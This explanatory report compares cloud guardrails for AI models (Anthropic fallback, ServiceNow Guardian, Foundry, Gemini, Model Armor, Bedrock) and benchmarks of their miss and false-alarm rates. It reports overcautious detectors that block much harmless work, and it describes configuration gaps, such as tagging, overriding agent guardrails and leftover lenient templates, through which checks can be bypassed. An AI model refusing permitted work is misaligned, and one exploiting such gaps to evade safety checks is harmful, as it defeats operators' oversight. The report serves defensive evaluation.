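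With fallback, the remaining harm depends on what the weaker model can and will do. Fallback makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's skill, as in finding and exploiting software flaws. It would do little against insults or leaked salaries, which a weaker model can produce just as easily. Anthropic reported that its classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but it ran that test with blocking instead of fallback. The test therefore shows how well the classifiers detected those tasks, but it doesn't measure how much help an attacker would get from the weaker model, Opus 4.8.

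Developers who use Fable 5 in their own software have to set up fallback themselves. Otherwise, a flagged request comes back as a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how the system has since expanded to more models and categories. Another model takes over in some categories, but the refusal stands in others. For example, Anthropic recommends no fallback for requests for a model to reproduce its internal reasoning. The user also gets a refusal if the fallback model is overloaded.

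The response includes the name of the model that wrote it, so a developer can measure how often requests fall back to a weaker model. After one fallback, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This avoids repeated refusals, but one false alarm can also send harmless follow-up questions to the weaker model. To recognise the conversation, Anthropic stores a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, instead of the messages.

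At the June launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a classifier refused before the model had written anything. It now charges for such refusals in three categories where, as of September 2026, it measures few false positives: biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract a model's reasoning. Cybersecurity refusals are still free, which suggests that the classifier for that category still blocks a fair amount of legitimate work.

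## What do default guardrails cover, and which rule wins when several apply?

Setting a guardrail to block has no effect in applications where the guardrail doesn't run, and default guardrails can leave a lot of traffic unchecked. ServiceNow's Now Assist Guardian consists of three guardrails, and ServiceNow gives each a different scope:

| Guardrail | Where it runs | Initial setting |
|---|---|---|
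| Prompt injection detection | All generative AI features | On, log-only |
| Offensive-content detection | Selected skills | On, log-only |
| Sensitive-topic filters | Chatbot conversations in HR and customer service | Off |

A skill is ServiceNow's name for one generative function, such as summarising an incident. ServiceNow lists offensive-content detection as available for skills in IT support, HR and customer service, among others, but only for summarisation in legal services and accounts payable. An unlisted skill still gets the prompt injection check, but Guardian won't flag offensive language in the skill's output. A company should check that detection is running even for listed skills, because ServiceNow instructs administrators to switch it on for each workflow.

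The 16 categories of "offensive" content include deceptive lending, conspiracy theories and copyright infringement, so a flag on a supplier's record may have nothing to do with bad language. ServiceNow defines each category by what the model should not do and what it can do. In the fraud category, for example, the model should not help with a scam but can teach people to recognise one.

None of the three guardrails compares an answer with the company's own documents. If the HR assistant tells an employee they can take a month more parental leave than the policy allows, Guardian would not block the answer for that error.

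### Two descriptions of ServiceNow's detectors

According to ServiceNow's documentation, updated on March 12, 2026, Guardian is built on the company's own small language model. MdKamranA, the ServiceNow employee, described it differently in a post from about May 8, 2026. In that description, Virtue AI's TextGuard detector scans every text for prompt injection and offensive content. When TextGuard flags something, GPT OSS 120B, an open language model from OpenAI, reviews the decision.

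Neither page explains the difference. ServiceNow may have changed the design between the two dates, or the documentation may contain an outdated sentence. The post is probably the better guide because it is newer and much more detailed, but a company that has to name its detectors to an auditor should ask ServiceNow.

The design in the post is a cascade, so the second model can remove false alarms but can't catch anything that TextGuard misses. The second model receives TextGuard's assessment and is instructed to overrule it only on clear evidence of a mistake, although MdKamranA calls the review independent. For prompt injection, it must accept TextGuard's score unless the score is demonstrably wrong. It may therefore uphold some false alarms that it would reject if it received only the text.

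Each Now Assist service can also exclude text that is irrelevant to the check. This reduces noise, but if an attacker planted an instruction in the excluded text, Guardian would not check it.

Many ServiceNow customers may not be using ServiceNow's own detectors. By default, the guardrail provider depends on where the skill's language model runs. A model hosted on Azure gets Microsoft's safety service, a model hosted by Amazon gets Bedrock Guardrails, and any other model gets ServiceNow's detectors. If a company moves a skill from an Azure model to an Amazon one, the detector changes too and may flag different texts, even though nobody has changed the guardrail settings. An administrator can avoid this by choosing a provider explicitly.

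### Defaults on Foundry and Google Cloud

Microsoft Foundry assigns models a guardrail called Microsoft.DefaultV2 unless the customer chooses another. Google Cloud protects its Gemini models with some filters that customers can configure and others that they can't.

| | Text models on Foundry | Gemini on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | Hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm from medium severity, in prompts and responses; jailbreaks in prompts; protected text and code in responses | Fixed filters, including one for child sexual abuse material |
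| What the customer can change | Thresholds and extra controls; switching a harm category off needs Microsoft's approval | Thresholds for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content |
| Not covered by default | Low-severity content, instructions hidden in documents, personal data in general, unsupported claims | The four configurable categories and a dedicated check for prompt injection |

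Microsoft's examples for each severity level show what the medium threshold lets through. "I hate you! You are so stupid" counts as low-severity hate, so a chatbot could say it to a customer. In the self-harm category, a message is also low severity if someone has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. A company that wants to catch the insult can lower the threshold for hate alone. If it also lowered the threshold for self-harm, the guardrail would block the request for help.

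Microsoft trained and tested the filters for these four categories on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in other languages. MdKamranA's list of languages for testing Guardian includes Dutch but neither Spanish nor Chinese. A company whose staff write in a language its provider hasn't tested should test the default itself before relying on it.

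Foundry's default also excludes Whisper, a model that transcribes speech. If an application passes the transcript to a chat model, that model's guardrail can check it, but Foundry's default does not check transcripts that an application only displays.

Gemini's defaults are much looser. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the four configurable filters have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a filter is off, Google returns no scores for it, so the operator has none to log. Google's *Safety settings* says the filters are off because the model itself is safe, and recommends changing the default only if an application consistently needs it.

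Google's pages differ on what the fixed protections cover. *Safety and content filters* lists child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* lists child sexual abuse material and copied copyrighted content. *Understand and configure safety settings* names child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples. The last list may include refusals trained into the model. Child abuse is the only subject on all three lists, so an operator who needs one of the other protections should test for it.

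The configurable filters check only responses, even when an operator switches them on. Google recommends the defaults alone for workflows where nobody expects malicious input, which rules out most public chatbots. A customer who wants to screen prompts can add Model Armor, but its integration with Google's Gemini platform doesn't scan uploaded files such as PDFs.

The configurable filters give each response two scores in each category, one for how likely it is to be harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. One of Google's code samples shows how strict they can be. It sets all four filters to their most sensitive level, tells Gemini to be as mean as possible, and asks for disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The harassment filter blocks the answer, with a probability score of 0.72 and a severity score of 0.31. Google classes both scores as medium, so a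 filter set to block only high scores would have let the answer through.

The same response can also get different treatment depending on whether the operator sets the threshold through Google's API or its web console. By default, a filter set through the API uses both probability and severity scores, while one set in the console uses only probability. A filter that blocks only high scores would therefore stop a response with low probability but high severity if set through the API, but pass it if set in the console.

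Defaults also depend on the model. For Anthropic's Claude, Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier for suspected child sexual abuse material that checks only images in requests, not Claude's answers.

### When several settings apply

All these platforms let an operator configure guardrails at more than one level, and each platform has its own rule for combining them. ServiceNow has guardrail settings for the instance (the customer's whole installation) and for the individual skill. Google Cloud's Model Armor has floors, which are minimum settings, usually for a project, and templates, which are sets of filters that a developer can name in a request.

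| Settings that meet | Result |
|---|---|
| ServiceNow instance and skill, for prompt injection | The more protective setting applies |
| Foundry model and agent | The agent's guardrail replaces the model's |
| Google project floor and request template | The template replaces the floor |
| Google project floor and Gemini filters | Both run, and the stricter outcome holds |
| Google request template and Gemini filters | The request fails with an error |
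| Bedrock organisation, account and request | All run, and the strictest control applies |

ServiceNow's rule is the simplest. Guardian compares the instance's setting with the skill's and applies whichever is stricter, so the owner of a skill can tighten the company's rule but not loosen it. For example, if the instance only logs prompt injection and the HR skill blocks it, Guardian blocks it in the HR skill. If the instance blocks it and the skill only logs it, Guardian still blocks it.

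This prevents a careless team from removing a protection, but it also rules out reasonable exceptions. For example, records in ServiceNow's security incident product may quote phishing emails or attack prompts. If Guardian keeps blocking summaries of these records, setting the summarization skill to log-only won't help. The administrator has to set the whole instance to log-only and switch blocking back on for every other skill that needs it.

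### How a stricter setting can disappear on Foundry

Microsoft (2025) introduced guardrails for individual agents at its Ignite conference. Before that, customers could apply them only to models. An agent without its own guardrail inherits its model's. Microsoft says that an agent's own guardrail "fully overrides" the model's.

Suppose a model's guardrail blocks personal data and violent content of medium or high severity. A team builds an agent on the model and gives the agent a new guardrail that blocks only high-severity violence. A medium-severity threat sent directly to the model produces an error. The same threat sent through the agent reaches the model, and the agent can also reveal a customer's home address, unless the model itself declines.

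If a team creates a new guardrail for an agent just to check tool calls, the agent loses every control it inherited from the model's guardrail unless the team adds it again. It is safer to copy all the model's controls into the new guardrail first. Later improvements to the model's guardrail no longer affect the agent, so the team also has to repeat them in the agent's guardrail.

Microsoft illustrates the rule with a model whose violence detection is set to High and an agent whose violence detection is set to Low. The example is hard to interpret because the documentation describes Low as flagging content of low severity and above, which would make it the strictest level, but labels it the least restrictive. The agent clearly has no violence controls for tool calls or tool responses, so Foundry doesn't scan them for violence. Operators should therefore test a threshold with sample texts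 of different severities.

Companies can also set minimum guardrails for all model deployments in a subscription or a smaller group of resources, using what Microsoft calls a guardrail policy. A scan lists each deployment's violations of the policy, and someone then has to correct the settings. An administrator can exempt particular deployments, such as test systems. Because the policy covers model deployments, a compliant model could still serve an agent with a weaker guardrail, so administrators should check agents separately.

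### Floors and templates on Google Cloud

Consider a project whose floor blocks harassment from medium confidence upwards. A developer created a template before the floor existed, and it blocks only high-confidence harassment. A user then sends a prompt that makes Gemini write an insult, which every detector rates as medium. The table published by Google Cloud implies these results:

| What the request specifies | What runs | The insult |
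|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The floor | Blocked |
| Gemini's harassment filter, high only | The floor and the Gemini filter | Blocked |
| The old template | The template | Let through |
| The old template and the Gemini filter | Nothing, because the request is invalid | No answer |

The second row is uncertain because Google's documentation is inconsistent. According to a ranked list on the same page, Gemini's filters apply only when there is no template or floor, but according to the table, they run alongside them. The floor blocks the insult either way in this example, but the difference would matter if the Gemini filter were stricter.

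According to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, customers can't create or update a template that is less strict than the floor. But a less strict template created before the floor was set keeps working. It only produces a warning in Google's Security Command Center, and only for customers who pay for one of its two higher tiers. An administrator who introduces a floor should therefore review all existing templates.

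The listed violations that trigger this warning are missing filters and confidence levels that are too lenient. The list doesn't cover whether the template blocks or only inspects, so an operator should test whether an inspect-only template with the right filters can override a floor that blocks.

A company can set a floor for the whole organisation, for a folder of projects or for a single project, and the most local floor overrides the others. In Google's example, a folder's floor requires a filter for malicious links, and the floor of a project inside it requires prompt injection detection. Templates in the project must include the injection filter, but they apparently no longer need the link filter, because the project's floor overrides the folder's.

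Project administrators can also disable the floor inherited from the organisation, so the company has to limit who can edit floor settings if it wants that floor to be a minimum everywhere. The organisation's floor only sets requirements for templates. To have Model Armor screen Gemini requests that don't specify a template, the company has to configure a floor in each project.

### Enforcement across an organisation on Amazon Bedrock

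Amazon's system comes closest to setting minimum checks that local teams can't remove. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (April 3, 2026) introduced a way to apply one guardrail to every Bedrock model call in an organisation. Previously, a company with dozens of AWS accounts, one for each department or project, had to configure guardrails in each.

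AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) explains how organisation, account and application guardrails combine. For example, if the organisation's guardrail blocks hate speech, the finance department's account bars investment advice, and one application masks email addresses, a request from that application goes through all three. If two guardrails contain the same control, the stricter version applies. An organisation-wide block on email addresses would therefore presumably override the application's masking, and its users would get an error instead of a placeholder.

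Local developers could still weaken the check by tagging one harmless sentence in a prompt, because the check then covers only the tagged text. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes two ways to handle these tags. "Comprehensive" ignores them and checks everything, while "selective" checks only the tagged text.

Comprehensive mode is the default, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*. In selective mode, if the developer adds no tags, Bedrock checks all the conversation messages but none of the system prompt. This is reasonable if the system prompt contains only the operator's fixed instructions, but risky if the application also inserts text from outside documents there.

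The central guardrail also covers only calls to Bedrock, so it doesn't check an application's direct calls to another supplier's model. The company has to create a guardrail in each AWS region where it wants enforcement. Administrators can exclude models, and must exclude embedding models (which turn text into numbers for searching), because these don't support guardrails and calls to them would otherwise fail.

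Central control also makes mistakes more damaging. If an administrator mistypes the guardrail's identifier in the policy, all Bedrock calls fail in the accounts the policy covers. AWS recommends attaching a new policy to a few accounts first.

Before any request arrives, AWS merges the policies that assign guardrails for the organisation, its units and each account into one effective policy. AWS's *Understanding management policy inheritance* shows that a lower-level policy can replace an inherited value. If the top-level policy assigns a strict guardrail and the marketing unit's policy assigns a lenient one in the same entry, marketing's effective policy contains only the lenient one.

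Only the organisation's main account or an administrator it appoints can manage these policies, so the strict guardrail is more likely to be lost by mistake than because a department defied the rules. Whoever writes the top-level policy can prevent this with a setting that forbids lower-level changes. Administrators can also look up an account's effective policy after each change to check that the strict guardrail is still there.

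### What "layered" means in practice

Many of the guardrails described here switch another one off, even though vendors call such arrangements layered protection. A company that counts the guardrails in its configuration may therefore overestimate its protection, and it needs to know which ones run on a particular request.

Guardrail layers that run together may add less protection than expected. Suppose a Bedrock customer filters hate speech at both the organisation and the application level, with a stricter threshold in the application. If both levels use the same detector, the looser filter catches nothing that the stricter one misses, but AWS charges for both. The looser filter is still useful because it keeps working if someone removes the application's guardrail. Two different detectors would catch more, but would also raise more false alarms.

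Replacement has a legitimate use, because some applications need looser rules than the rest of the company. Google's example is a video game whose dialogue may have to include content that a filter rates as dangerous. The owner of one skill couldn't make such an exception under ServiceNow's rule. A team can make one for a single agent under Foundry's rule, but may remove other protections without noticing.

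On platforms that support word lists, an operator can find out which layers are active by adding a different nonsense word to each guardrail's list, then sending the words one at a time. If a word gets through, the guardrail that should have blocked it didn't run, is only logging, or doesn't check that part of the request. The responses may also help, since Bedrock's include information about the enforced guardrail and Google's sample error message identifies the floor setting as the source of the block. The operator should repeat the test through every route available to users, because a direct call to a model and a call through an agent can trigger different guardrails.

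## How often do guardrails miss harmful text or block harmless text?

In one test on general English prompts, four commercial services missed between 30% and 58% of the harmful ones and flagged between 5% and 16% of the harmless ones. On rules about finance or workplace conduct, some services missed nearly all the harmful text. The harmless texts in such tests often deal with sensitive subjects, so false alarms are probably less common in ordinary use than in the tests.

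Missing harmful text and blocking harmless text hurt different people. A miss can harm whoever reads the answer or a third party, such as a fraud victim, and the company may be held responsible. A false alarm keeps a user from getting an answer to a legitimate question and takes up a reviewer's time. Most tests report F1, which combines both errors into one number.

### Four guard models on the same texts

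*Safety-Flag* (Hu, September 2026) reports missed harmful text and blocked harmless text separately. Hu gave every detector the same texts, about 200 from each of seven public safety tests, roughly half of them harmful. The comparison of guard models includes no cloud services and leaves out one of the seven tests, which covers everyday moral judgements that these models weren't built for. The last two columns below apply the measured rates to an invented set of 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful.

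| Guard model | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | Misses in 10,000 messages | False alarms in 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 34.5% | 4.8% | 35 | 475 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 50.2% | 3.8% | 50 | 376 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 10.9% | 13.1% | 11 | 1,297 |
| Aegis (7B) | 16.7% | 18.7% | 17 | 1,851 |

Google's ShieldGemma missed more harmful text than the other guardrails, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. It let through most of the harmful texts from BeaverTails, a test with 14 categories of harm. An operator who cares only about those four types would probably see fewer misses.

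To choose between detectors, Hu weighs the errors by how common harmful text is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm:

cost = (1 − *p*) × *f* + *p* × *k* × *m*

If 1% of messages are harmful, WildGuard is a better choice than Llama Guard 3 only when a miss does more than about 35 times as much damage as a false alarm. If 10% are harmful, the threshold falls to about 3 times. Llama Guard 3 would probably work better for an internal tool that summarises tickets, and WildGuard for a public chatbot that attracts a lot of abuse. WildGuard's results may overstate its accuracy, though, because its training data overlaps with one of the six tests.

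Some operators prompt a general language model to act as the detector. The six models that Hu tested this way flagged 32.9% of the harmless texts on average and missed 18.2% of the harmful ones. Llama 3.1 8B flagged the highest share of harmless texts, 85% across all seven tests.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected the error rates. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous and harmful ones that resemble them, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 97% of the harmless prompts. The figure fell to 49% when Hu rephrased the instruction, and to 33% when Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On the moral-judgement texts, OLMo-2-7B missed 80% of the harmful texts before the same swap and flagged 73% of the harmless ones after it. Anyone who uses a general model this way should measure both error rates again after every edit to the prompt.

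Guardrails can harm the same groups of people both by blocking harmless text and by missing harmful text. For example, Llama 3.1 8B flagged a person's account of coming out to their parents, while OLMo-2-7B passed a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

### What happens outside English

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, December 2025) compared detectors in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. The general part of the test uses 600 English prompts from existing safety tests, with machine translations edited by native speakers, so every detector faced the same 349 harmful and 251 harmless prompts in each language. The paper reports F1 and false-positive rates. The miss rates below are calculated from those figures and the prompt counts. Each cell gives the miss rate first, then the false-positive rate.

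| Detector | English | Indonesian | Thai | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 58% / 7% | 69% / 5% | 77% / 6% | 88% / 6% |
| Google Model Armor | 50% / 16% | 59% / 15% | 52% / 19% | 75% / 18% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 46% / 5% | 60% / 4% | 64% / 5% | 100% / 0% |
| Lakera Guard | 30% / 12% | 36% / 4% | 46% / 3% | 37% / 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 21% / 12% | 27% / 12% | 29% / 12% | 43% / 11% |

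Azure, Model Armor and OpenAI's endpoint missed far more harmful text in Burmese than in English, while their false-positive rates stayed level or fell. Burmese speakers would therefore see few harmless questions blocked but get much less protection than English speakers. OpenAI's endpoint flagged nothing in Burmese, so a company's guardrail log would show no violations even if users were breaking the rules.

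Lowering the threshold can close some of these gaps. Tasawong and colleagues also used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well each detector's scores separate harmful from harmless prompts across all thresholds. Random scores would get about 58 out of 100 on this set, because 58% of the prompts are harmful. OpenAI's endpoint got 88.0 in English and 85.7 in Indonesian, so a lower threshold would probably catch many of the Indonesian prompts it missed. In Burmese it got 58.3, almost no better than random, so no threshold would help.

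Gemma 3 27B, a general language model, had the opposite problem. In Burmese, it missed only about 3% of the harmful prompts but flagged 70.5% of the harmless ones. Its F1 of 78.3 was still higher than Llama Guard 3's 69.2. A program that flagged every prompt would have scored 73.6 on this set, so a guardrail can have a respectable F1 and still block so many harmless prompts that the assistant is almost useless.

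### Workplace rules and professional jargon

General tests mostly cover familiar harms such as hate and violence. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, June 2025) is instead based on more than 150 published policies, including companies' codes of conduct, guidance from bar associations and financial regulators' reports. The researchers extracted over 1,000 rules and had language models write texts that broke each one. A model then edited each text as little as possible to make its purpose harmless, for example by turning a request to commit an abuse into a request to prevent it.

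The team ran 19 guardrails in their default configurations on more than 100,000 such texts. The table shows the share of violating texts that six of the guardrails missed. The HR column covers the conduct rules of firms such as Microsoft, NVIDIA and Adobe.

| Detector | HR | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 97.4% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.2% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 56.7% | 47.0% | 66.9% | 20.3% |
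| OpenAI's newer moderation endpoint | 94.0% | 90.9% | 95.2% | 53.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 76.3% | 39.4% | 34.2% | 24.1% |
| WildGuard | 27.7% | 22.9% | 36.2% | 13.8% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 10.9% | 14.0% | 25.7% | 10.0% |

Insider trading isn't one of the four harms that Azure's main filters cover. Azure's 100% in finance shows that a bank can't rely on these filters to enforce its conduct rules, but it is weak evidence of how well they detect the harms they were built for. But coverage explains only part of the result. On hate speech as Instagram's policy defines it, Azure's F1 was 33.2, compared with 59.9 for Bedrock and 77.7 for Llama Guard 3.

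The false alarm rate is harder to work out from these results because the main comparison gives only F1 and recall. On a set that is half harmful, those figures imply that Bedrock flagged roughly 12% of the harmless finance texts, though this is an estimate because the published figures may average over several categories. False alarms like these would affect people such as a compliance officer who wants to recognise money laundering and asks how launderers split up payments.

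High recall in the same results can be as misleading as a low score. Llama Guard 2 caught 86.6% of the violations in law, more than any other detector, but its F1 was only 62.2, below the 66.7 that flagging everything would have scored on a balanced set. It must have flagged most of the harmless legal texts too, so a law firm's assistant that used it would have refused routine work.

Context improved most detectors' results. F1 was higher on conversations than on single statements or requests for 12 of 14 detectors on the code texts and 13 of 14 on the cybersecurity texts. Tasawong and colleagues found that context reduced missed harmful replies but increased false alarms. When a prompt and its reply were both harmful, Llama Guard 3 flagged the prompt but missed the reply in 26% of exchanges with the prompt hidden and 16% with it visible. When only the prompt was harmful, it wrongly flagged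 the reply in 1% of exchanges with the prompt hidden and 4% with it visible.

Results also depend on the product version. OpenAI's older, text-only endpoint caught 0.4% of the cybersecurity violations, and the newer one 46.9%. On Instagram's rules, average F1 rose from 29.4 for the first Llama Guard to 60.5 for the fourth, although the hate speech score fell slightly between the third and the fourth. Kang and colleagues give no version numbers for the cloud services, so a buyer can't tell whether the supplier has updated the detector since the test. Two of the researchers are also affiliated with Virtue AI, the maker of TextGuard, which isn't among the 19.

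*EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, March 2026), from the Korean university KAIST and KakaoBank, tests guardrails on technical language. Its 2,275 test examples are built around terms from finance, medicine and law. In one, a user asks for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding one could mislead investors. The table gives F1 on prompts, with the average over six public safety tests for comparison.

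| Detector | Finance | Medicine | Law | Public tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 6.0 | 21.7 | 18.7 | 48.1 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 36.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 78.9 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| ExpGuard (7B) | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 85.7 |

If about half of the prompts are harmful, a very low F1 score must come mainly from misses. Azure's overall score of 14.1 would then mean that it missed at least 85% of the harmful prompts, however many false alarms it raised. The victims of those harmful requests would be investors, patients or parties to a lawsuit. For the detectors that scored in the 70s and 80s, F1 alone can't show whether they missed harmful requests or flagged harmless ones from bankers, doctors and lawyers.

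Choi and colleagues conclude that general guardrails lack the knowledge to recognise harm hidden in jargon. But WildGuard had no special training in these fields and still did about as well on the specialist prompts as on the public tests, which suggests that lack of knowledge is only part of the explanation. The categories a service covers probably matter more than its vocabulary. ExpGuard, the team's own model, also had an advantage because its training data was made in much the same way as the test. When the team trained it without the specialist examples, its overall F1 on these prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3, close to WildGuard's 84.4.

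### Disagreement over what counts as harmful

Whether a detector has missed a harmful text depends on how people labelled the text, and reasonable people label texts differently. The Thai part of SEA-SafeguardBench includes a request to mock a Bangkok museum as creepy and not worth visiting. Annotators labelled the request harmful, so when Llama Guard 3 let it through, that counted as a miss. Many companies would be happy for their assistant to answer it.

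Another part of the same test uses prompts that ask for content encouraging people to break local customs. The annotators disagreed so often that the team added a third label, "sensitive", for texts that might upset some people or that had no majority verdict. Criticism of the Thai royal family is one example. About 52% of the 3,010 prompts in this part got that label.

The detectors return only "safe" or "harmful", so the team had to count sensitive texts as one or the other. It counted sensitive prompts as safe, reasoning that the model can still answer them carefully, and sensitive responses as harmful. Under this rule, 22% of the prompts are harmful. Counting sensitive prompts as harmful would have raised that share to 75%, and a detector that passed them would have been wrong instead of correct on about half of the set.

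The choice also affects the paper's claim that detectors do much worse on cultural questions. On English prompts, the average area under the precision-recall curve was 36.4 points lower in the cultural part than in the general part. But a detector that scored prompts at random would also have fallen, from about 58 to 22, because harmful prompts are rarer in the cultural part. Azure fell from 80.0 to 37.6, but its lead over random scoring shrank only from 22 points to about 15. Cultural questions do seem harder, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

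Specialist text raises similar problems. For the finance part of Choi and colleagues' test, bank employees marked a prompt as unsafe only if it clearly sought illegal behaviour or a way around the law. Language models labelled the medical and legal parts, and no specialists in those fields checked the labels. When a reply in the wider dataset explained how to profit from delays between currency markets, one labelling model called it fraud and the other two considered it harmless. A trading firm and a consumer bank might disagree in the same way.

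### Why scores from different tests can't be ranked together

Azure's results varied widely between test sets within a single paper. Choi and colleagues ran it on six public sets of prompts. On OpenAI's moderation set, which concentrates on the same four harms as Azure's filters, it had the highest F1 of all the detectors they tested, at 80.6, ahead of Llama Guard 3 (79.1) and WildGuard (72.0). On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, Azure scored 5.3 and Llama Guard 3 scored 98.9. A buyer who looked at only one of these tests could choose or reject Azure depending on which one it was.

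The threshold for flagging text affects the results as much as the definition of harm does. Many tests use a threshold of 0.5, but Tasawong and colleagues found that the F1 of both Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma peaked at around 0.1. Hu used the models' normal verdicts, so at a lower threshold ShieldGemma might miss fewer than 50.2% of the harmful texts but raise more false alarms. If a test tunes the threshold for one detector and leaves another at its default, the difference between their scores partly reflects the tuning.

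Some services return a few severity or confidence levels instead of a continuous score, so testers must convert the levels to numbers. Tasawong and colleagues spaced them evenly between 0 and 1 for Azure (eight levels), Model Armor (four) and Lakera (five). With a cut-off of 0.5, Azure would flag a text from level 4 upwards. Lakera's middle level, "likely", falls exactly on 0.5, so those texts would be flagged only if the rule were "0.5 or above" rather than "above 0.5". Even spacing is also a guess, since one step on a supplier's scale may mean a much larger increase in risk than the next. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only final verdicts, but the balance between missing harmful text and blocking harmless text then depends on the supplier's default threshold.

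If a detector's training data overlaps with a test, its score can rise without the detector getting better at judging new text. The training data for WildGuard and Aegis overlaps with the tests of the same names, so Hu reports those results separately. Outsiders cannot check for such overlap in cloud services whose training data is secret.

Determined users can get past many filters. A low miss rate on ordinary harmful text doesn't measure how well a filter resists them, so operators need to test that separately.

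An operator can avoid most of these problems by testing the candidate guardrails on the same texts, labeled according to its own policy, at the threshold it intends to use. The harmless texts should come from real traffic, since that is where the false alarms will happen. With 200 harmful texts, a measured miss rate of 35% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 percentage points. A sample of that size would be enough to distinguish Llama Guard 3 from WildGuard at the rates Hu found, but probably not WildGuard from Aegis.

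## What is gained and lost by using a third-party cloud safety service?

A third-party safety service gives a company a working detector without having to train or host one. In return, the company sends its users' text to the supplier and depends on a detector it can't inspect and that may change without warning. Microsoft, Amazon and Google offer different terms on each of these points, and some of the drawbacks have a remedy.

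### What goes in and what comes back

All three services accept text over the network and can check the output of any language model, including a competitor's.

Azure AI Content Safety, which Microsoft now also markets as Foundry Safety, is a set of separate checks. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, the basic check rates up to 10,000 characters of text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Prompt Shields looks for attacks in a prompt and in up to five accompanying documents. Other checks look for copyrighted text, unsupported claims, or tool calls that don't fit the user's request. Customers can add word lists and train their own categories from examples.

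With Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, the customer configures a guardrail, then sends it text labelled as input or output. According to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), the response shows whether the guardrail intervened and what each filter detected, and includes replacement text (a masked version or the customer's standard refusal).

Google's Model Armor works from a template and returns a separate result for each filter. It can also check documents and images when an application calls it directly, but Google Cloud's *Overview* of the ready-made integrations shows that nearly all of them check only text.

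| | Azure AI Content Safety | Bedrock Guardrails | Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | A severity for each category | An action, a replacement text and confidence levels | Match or no match for each filter |
| What counts as a violation | The calling application decides | The guardrail's settings decide | The template's thresholds decide |
| Customer's own rules | Word lists, trained categories | Barred topics, word lists, patterns | Custom types of sensitive data |
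| Price | About $0.38 per 1,000 records | $0.15 per 1,000 text units for harmful content | $0.10 per million tokens, after 2 million free each month |

The Azure figure comes from Turbo360's guide to Azure costs, so a buyer should confirm it with Microsoft. The other figures come from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list and Google Cloud's *Model Armor* product page.

An assistant might handle a million exchanges a month, each with a 500-character prompt and a 1,500-character answer. Microsoft and Amazon charge for every started block of 1,000 characters, so each exchange counts as three blocks. Amazon Bedrock's content filters, which include a check for prompt attacks, would cost $450 a month. Microsoft Azure would cost about $1,140 for the harm categories and another $380 for Prompt Shields on the prompts. Google charges by the token and would cost about $50, assuming four characters per token.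 Claude Sonnet 5 would cost about $6,000 for the same traffic at AWS's prices, so the guardrail is a modest extra expense in all three cases.

Block pricing makes short texts cost more per character. An application that sends a 3,600-character answer to Bedrock in 50-character pieces as it streams pays for 72 units instead of four. Location also affects the price. In Amazon's separate European Sovereign Cloud, the older version of the same content filters costs about €0.26 per 1,000 units, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*.

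ServiceNow charges nothing extra for any of the three providers, according to MdKamranA.

### What an adapter has to translate

An adapter is software that calls different safety services and converts their results into one format. ServiceNow's Guardian contains such an adapter, so an administrator gets the same logs and settings with every provider. The adapter has to cut texts to the length each service accepts, match up the categories, and turn severities or confidence levels into a verdict. Each of these steps can change what the guardrail catches.

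The simplest problem is the length of the text. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, part of the AISIX gateway's documentation, describes an adapter that splits long texts into pieces of at most 10,000 characters and checks them one after another. A 45,000-character document therefore needs five calls and takes about five times as long to check as a short one. Splitting can also separate a harmful request from the sentence that makes it recognisable as harmful.

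The verdict is harder to get right because it depends on the severity threshold. Mozilla.ai's *Azure Content Safety* page describes an adapter that receives severities from 0 to 7 and by default rejects a text if any category reaches 2. Tasawong and colleagues counted a text as harmful only at level 4 or above. The same detector can therefore seem stricter or more lenient depending on the adapter.

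Mozilla.ai's adapter can also average the severities of the four categories instead of taking the highest. A text with a severity of 6 for violence and 0 for everything else then averages 1.5, and the adapter passes it. To produce a score between 0 and 1, the adapter divides the severity by 7, so a text that it rejects at severity 2 scores only 0.29. An operator who reads that score as a probability would conclude that the text is probably fine.

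A simple yes-or-no format loses several useful things:

- **Masked text.** Bedrock can return a message with the card number removed. An adapter that keeps only the verdict leaves the platform to block the whole message or let it through.
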